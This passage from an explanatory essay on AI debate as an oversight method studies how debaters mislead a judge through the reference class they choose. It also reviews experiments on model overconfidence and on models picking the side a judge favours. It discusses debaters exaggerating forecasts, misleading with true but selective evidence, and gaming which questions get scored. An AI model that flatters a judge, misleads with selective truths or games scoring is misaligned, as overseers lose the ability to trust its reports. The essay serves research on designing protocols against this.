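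Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others contained three copies of one model. The three members received either the same background information or different parts of it. Schneider and Schramm scored the forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Background information | Before | After | *p*-value |
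|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Split between them | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Split between them | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The improvement in the first row is about as large as the gain from assigning a probability of 61.8% instead of 60.6% to what happened. It was the only significant result of the four, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Schneider and Schramm had expected the models to gain by pooling different information. But the background information didn't significantly improve the first forecasts, so the experiment couldn't test that idea well.

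If different models tend to use different reference classes, reading one another's reasons might introduce each model to a class it had missed. The study didn't examine this. Its models also had no incentive to hide an unfavourable class or exaggerate a favourable one, so the results can't show what would happen if two models were competing to win.

Panels of AI judges showed a similar pattern in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. After discussing a debate, mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from five models, improved in accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the single-model panels, judges tended to adopt the majority's answer, and those in the minority switched more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the improvement may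 not have come from the mix of models.

Human judges did best when researchers combined their separate verdicts and gave more weight to the more confident judges. With this method, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

### Whether a debater's confidence can guide the judge

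Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point. This would help the judge only if confident debaters were more often right. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten language models on six policy questions. After each of the three rounds, they asked the debaters to bet privately on their chance of winning.

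The two sides' chances of winning should add up to 100%, so the average bet should be 50%. The average opening bet was 72.9%, and it rose to 83.3% by the final round. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% confident that they would win. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, averaging 65%.

The models stayed overconfident when they debated copies of themselves, and their average bet on winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the instructions said that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. It rose less when models were asked to consider why the opponent might win, from 67.0% to 70.1%, but was still about 20 points too high.

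Comparing the two bets may mislead a judge, because some models bet higher than others. Yes could be 90% confident and No 75% confident even if Yes doesn't have the better case. Average opening bets in debates between different models ranged from 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The policy questions had no agreed answers, and the AI models that judged the debates often disagreed, so Prasad and Nguyen couldn't test whether the more confident side deserved to win. The models they used are also now old.

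Even a well-calibrated bet on winning would forecast the judge's decision, not the event. The debater arguing Yes could be 80% sure of persuading this judge while believing that the tunnel has only a 30% chance of opening on time. A judge who wants to use a debater's confidence should ask for the second number, though the debater has a reason to distort that too if it affects who wins.

The side that a debater chooses to defend may not reveal what he believes either. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues used 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions to which four models had given consistent answers. They then described to each model a judge who was likely to disagree with it, and let the model choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side that would appeal to the judge. If a debater knows that the judge admires this contractor, his decision to argue Yes may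 reflect her opinion more than the tunnel's prospects.

The same experiment offers some support for debate, because models were more persuasive when they argued for their stated beliefs. But when another AI model compared pairs of arguments, it rated the ones that contradicted the debater's stated beliefs higher in quality. A well-made argument for the contractor's record is therefore weak evidence that the debater would use that record in its own forecast.

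A judge's own confidence is more informative, though it tends to be too high. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, people who read debates gave the right verdict 61.3% of the time. They were right in 74.0% of the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence, and in 75.0% of those they gave with at least 85% confidence. Judges in the COVID-19 study were also most overconfident when they reported more than 80% confidence. These figures come from questions with known answers, but they give a judge some reason to lower her confidence if she feels 85% sure that she has picked the better reference class.

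## Debate rules that make an honest choice of class pay

The judge can't rely on her own confidence or a debater's, so the rules should make a debater better off citing the reference class he believes is the best guide than the one that helps him most. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would win because lying is harder than refuting a lie. It is less clear how this applies when a debater says nothing false and misleads only by his choice of class.

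### Refuting a choice of class

Some misleading choices are easy to refute. If Yes cites the contractor's 12 out of 20, No can tell the judge in one sentence about the 6 out of 40 tunnels that Yes left out. No can also test Yes's way of choosing a class on other cases. Suppose Yes searched through a hundred irrelevant features and found a group of ten projects, six of which opened on time. Because the feature makes no difference, about 30% of new projects with it will open on time. Forecasting 60% for them gives an expected Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for forecasting 30%. With enough new projects, No can show that the class was a fluke.

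But No can't point to a false statement, and Yes can answer each challenge with another class. Finding a misleading class is also about as easy as finding one that counters it. Yes has a 99% chance of finding at least six on-time projects in one of his hundred groups of ten, and No has a better than 90% chance of finding a group with no on-time projects.

Irving and colleagues noticed a similar difficulty in debates about random processes. A debater can answer a misleading sample with another plausible sample that points the other way. This may show that samples can't settle the question, but Irving and colleagues warn that a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a reasonable sample.

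Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a related problem from trials where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could make several claims that were each correct but misleading together. The opponent had to dispute one of them, though none was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round that debaters could dispute like any other claim. The question was which answer is better, given everything said in that round. This would let No accept the count of 12 out of 20 but dispute the step from that count to a forecast for a tunnel. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies the same danger outside debate, where posts that are each true lead a language model to an unsupported conclusion.

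The extra question lets No object, but the judge still has to decide whether he is right. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge reached by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge generalised from data, and say that debate is designed to check the first kind. Debaters can narrow a disputed calculation down to one step, but they can't do that with a dispute about how well a contractor's record on stations predicts its record on tunnels, because the answer depends on a pattern across many projects.

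The central claim is plausible for false counts, and for classes found by searching if there are new cases to test them on. It has little bearing on a choice between two relevant classes, because it may be that neither debater is lying. However, a debater who argues for 60% while believing 33% is misleading the judge about his own forecast, and some rules can penalize that.

### The rules proposed in 2018

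In the original design, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong. In the tunnel debate, both could say 33%. An organiser who assigns one debater to Yes and the other to No gives up this protection.

If debaters have to state their confidence in each point, as Irving and colleagues suggest, they need to give at least two numbers for a base rate. Yes might be 99% sure that the contractor opened 12 of 20 projects on time, but only 55% sure that this record predicts its tunnels better than the general record of tunnels does. Having to state the second number keeps him from relying on the accuracy of the first. But Prasad and Nguyen found that language models overstate their chances of winning, and they may also overstate their confidence that one record predicts better than another. The other debater, No, also can't show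 that 55% is too high unless the two agree on how to test which record predicts better.

The rule about confidence is needed because a debater can normally win by refuting a single point. That makes sense for a chain of reasoning, which fails if one step fails, but not for an argument with many independent parts. Suppose Yes starts from the 30% rate for all public projects and cites five independent advantages, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Together, the advantages raise the probability to 76%. If No refutes one, the probability is still 68%, and if he refutes two, it is 59%. He has to refute three to bring it below one half. A judge who ruled against Yes after one refutation would be ignoring four good pieces of evidence.

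Irving and colleagues would also let the judge punish misleading conduct that the other debater exposes, even if the result doesn't answer the original question. With rival classes, someone has to define what counts as misleading. It would be reasonable to penalise a debater for hiding how many classes he searched, or for leaving out a narrower class he knew about that has a reliable record. Leaving out the opponent's class shouldn't be enough, because both debaters do that. The opponent can often find the narrower class in the records, but can rarely prove how many classes the debater searched. The penalty can also make the better-supported answer lose, so an organiser who wants a forecast should record the judge's probability separately.

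A third rule rewards a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if he successfully argues that it is justified. Otherwise, debaters could plead ignorance about everything. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. In the tunnel debate, a debater could reasonably argue that the records don't show whether 15% or 60% is closer to the truth. It would be harder to argue that the records don't show whether the tunnel will probably be late, because most ways of combining the rates put its chance of opening on time below one half.

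Irving and colleagues point out that organisers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice when a debater should have pleaded ignorance and didn't. With forecasts, organisers can also check whether debaters pleaded ignorance too easily once the outcomes are known. They did if simple base rates would have scored much better than 0.25 on the questions they called unanswerable.

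### Commitment in the digit experiment

In the 2018 digit experiment, making the dishonest program name its false digit in advance raised the honest program's average win rate from 74.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 59.7% to 85.2% with four. The results also depended on the order of play, as the table shows.

| Pixels shown | Honest program's turn | No commitment | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
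| 4 | First | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Second | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | First | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Second | 81.5% | 90.4% |

With six pixels, commitment cut the advantage of playing second from 14 points to 3. This is encouraging for debates over reference classes, where the last debater to speak can introduce a class that nobody has time to answer.

But commitment also made the judge's task easier, because the judge had to compare only two digits instead of choosing among all ten. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from this. The programs could also still choose their pixels during the game. A debater who argues Yes has already committed to an answer, as the dishonest program did. Making him commit to a reference class would be more like making the program commit to its pixels, which Irving and colleagues didn't test.

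Base rates are also harder to judge than pixels. Each image had a known digit, so the researchers could train the judge on random pixels from the images until it learned which patterns went with which digits. To be trained the same way, the judge in the tunnel debate would need a large collection of past disputes over reference classes with known outcomes. The pixels also came from the image being judged, whereas base rates come from other projects.

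### Proposals for limiting the choice of class

Organisers could add rules that restrict how debaters choose their reference classes. The rules proposed below are untested in AI debate. Liu and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues didn't try them in their experiments.

**Debaters must name a class before looking up its rate.** This stops them from searching a hundred groups and citing the most favourable one. The rule doesn't work if they already know the rates, as an AI system trained on the same records might. Barron and Fries's attempt to hide a company's record from advisors may have failed for a similar reason. An organiser could also wait to assign sides until both debaters have named their classes, so that neither has a reason to prefer a class with a high or low rate.

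Barnes and Christiano suggest another way to hold AI debaters to what they say. The organiser saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. For example, No could ask a copy of Yes, saved before anyone looked up the rates, which class it would use. People can't be copied, so for human debates they suggest bringing in a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the exchange.

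**The organiser should test a debater's rule on other questions.** Yes would have to turn his reason for choosing the contractor's record into a general rule, such as "use a contractor's overall record even when the type of work is new to it". Suppose the organiser finds 60 past projects in which a contractor with a 60% record took on unfamiliar work with a 15% record, and 15 of the 60 opened on time. Forecasting 60% for all of them would have given a Brier score of 0.31, and forecasting 15% would have given 0.20. Lower scores are better, so this is evidence against Yes's rule on the exact point in dispute. Yes could still object that the 60 projects are a poor reference class for this tunnel, or word his rule so narrowly that it applies to hardly any past cases. Someone other than the debaters should therefore choose the test cases.

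**A neutral party could list the reference classes** without knowing their rates, and the debaters could add a class only if they gave a reason. This would make it harder to skew an average by adding near-duplicate classes. Barnes and Christiano gave a similar role to a "question-definer", who explained what a physics problem meant without seeing the debate or the answer. But listing relevant classes takes more judgement than explaining a question, and a neutral person can still leave out the best one.

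A judge who can't choose between the two classes could report a range of 15% to 60%. This is useful to someone who would book an opening ceremony only if the tunnel had at least a 70% chance of being ready, because both ends of the range are below 70%. Rewarding debaters for giving ranges is harder, because either outcome is consistent with both 15% to 60% and 0% to 100%. If the organiser scores each range by whichever end turns out worse, a debater does best by shrinking his range to a single number.

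An organiser could also draw a class at random from the relevant ones. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) proposes a similar approach for AI systems that might use their choice among many acceptable answers for some hidden purpose. It describes a game that would push the system to choose randomly among answers of similar quality, though it doesn't discuss base rates. Drawing a class at random would prevent a consistent slant over many debates but would be less accurate than averaging. If the tunnel's true chance is 33%, drawing 15% or 60% at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.27, while reporting their average gives 0.22.

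Organisers could also change the judge's instructions. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding, which might make them less swayed by style. They say this needs further testing.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which one side argues and the other assigns probabilities. It works roughly as follows:

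1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim simple enough to check.
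5. The judge checks that last claim directly.

Alice earns more the further Bob's probability is from the truth, but only if she named the direction of his error correctly. Suppose Bob gives the last claim 70% and Alice says this is too high. If the claim is false, she takes 0.7 from Bob. If it is true, he takes 0.3 from her. When 70% of such claims are true, she breaks even on average, so she can't gain from uncertainty Bob has stated accurately. In the earlier rounds, she earns rewards by predicting how Bob's probabilities for the smaller claims will conflict with the one he gave for the larger claim.

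This design addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, because Bob no longer has to find the flaw in a bad argument. If he knows that one of ten claims is false but not which one, he can give each a 90% chance of being true and still reject the conclusion that depends on all ten. Alice can't reliably gain from these estimates unless she knows more than he does about where the flaw is.

The drawback is that an honest Alice is sure to do well only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong. A lower *ρ* means a more stable argument. The claim that most of the contractor's projects opened on time would lose its majority if two of the 12 on-time projects were errors. Picking those two at random gives each project a 1-in-6 chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is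 6. The claim that most rail tunnels opened late would need 14 errors among 34 projects, so its *ρ* is about 2.4.

In the tunnel debate, Alice might support 60% by claiming that the count is correct, that the same managers will run the new project, and that good contractors usually stay punctual on unfamiliar work. Bob would have to give a probability for each claim, which would show where he disagrees. The judge can check the first two claims, and she can check the third if someone turns it into a count like the one of 60 past projects. But if the last claim is only that the contractor's record is the better guide, she has to rely on her impression, and the protocol treats her answer as the truth.

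The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the forecast either. It applies to yes-or-no questions whose answers have a proof that someone could check step by step, using human judgement where necessary. Nobody has such a proof about the tunnel before its opening date. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also guarantee good incentives only on average, not a correct verdict in every debate. They haven't tested the protocol experimentally, and in July 2026 they published a corrected version of the main theorem because the original definition of stability was wrong.

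### Rewards for accuracy and for persuasion

A simpler approach is to wait for the outcome and reward the debaters for accuracy. Suppose the tunnel's true chance of opening on time is 33%. The table compares three forecasts a debater could give.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Chance of beating a rival who says 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.221 | n/a |
| 15% | 0.254 | 67% |
| 60% | 0.294 | 33% |

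The honest forecast has the best expected score, so a debater who wants a good score has a reason to look for the class, or combination of classes, that predicts best. If his reward depends only on persuading the judge, he isn't penalized for saying 60%, and he does best to say it whenever he expects it to be more persuasive.

The last column shows why the organiser shouldn't just declare the more accurate debater the winner. The 15% forecast is worse on average, but it beats 33% whenever the tunnel opens late. Barnes and Christiano give a more extreme example: if a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% beats an honest one 98% of the time. They recommend training debaters to maximise a score that reflects the size of their errors, rather than to win as often as possible. Irving and colleagues likewise worry that a losing debater will take risks if only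 winning counts, and suggest that the judge award a score between −1 and 1.

The choice of score matters most when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. In the 98% example, the exaggeration worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, but it worsens the expected log loss, the score Schneider and Schramm used for their forecasts, by 0.086. An organiser of debates about rare disasters may therefore prefer log loss, although a debater who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

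Even a good scoring rule rewards honesty reliably only over many resolved questions. If every question had a true chance of 33%, an honest debater would need about 74 independent questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring a rival who always said 15%. Against a rival who always said 60%, about 33 questions would be enough.

Rewarding debaters for both accuracy and winning restores some of the incentive to exaggerate. A debater who believes 33% but says 60% worsens his expected Brier score by 0.073. If the exaggeration raises his chance of persuading the judge by 10 percentage points and a win is worth one point, he gains 0.1 points on average, which more than makes up for the loss. The organiser can give accuracy more weight, but small exaggerations are hard to deter because saying 38% worsens the expected score by only 0.0025.

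### Questions that resolve late or never

The new tunnel may not open for ten years, which is too long to wait before rewarding a debater. The organiser can instead ask about earlier milestones, such as whether digging will finish by a certain date. She can also train debaters on past projects and give them only the records available at the time, though a model may remember how a well-known project turned out. Both methods reward accuracy on questions that resemble the real one, so someone still has to judge whether they resemble it closely enough.

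Another option is to score the debaters against a later forecast by a better-informed judge. This gives quicker feedback, but it also gives the debaters a reason to predict what that judge will believe, and to influence her if they can.

If only some questions resolve, the organiser can score those and give them extra weight. For example, if one question in ten resolves and debaters can't tell which, multiplying the scores by ten keeps the expected penalty for exaggeration the same as if every question resolved. But debaters can often tell, since a question about next year's openings will probably resolve and one about what another contractor would have done never will. They could then be accurate only on the questions they expect to be scored and just try to persuade the judge on the rest.

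Some questions seem not to resolve because their wording is vague. A rule written before the debate should determine whether the question of whether the tunnel opened on time counts as No or as cancelled if the government abandons the project. Someone like Barnes and Christiano's question-definer could settle unforeseen cases without knowing which side would benefit.

If a question never resolves, the organiser can't reward accuracy on it. She can still check the counts, require debaters to name their classes in advance, and test their selection rules on other cases. Even a debater who passes all these checks may have chosen the wrong class.
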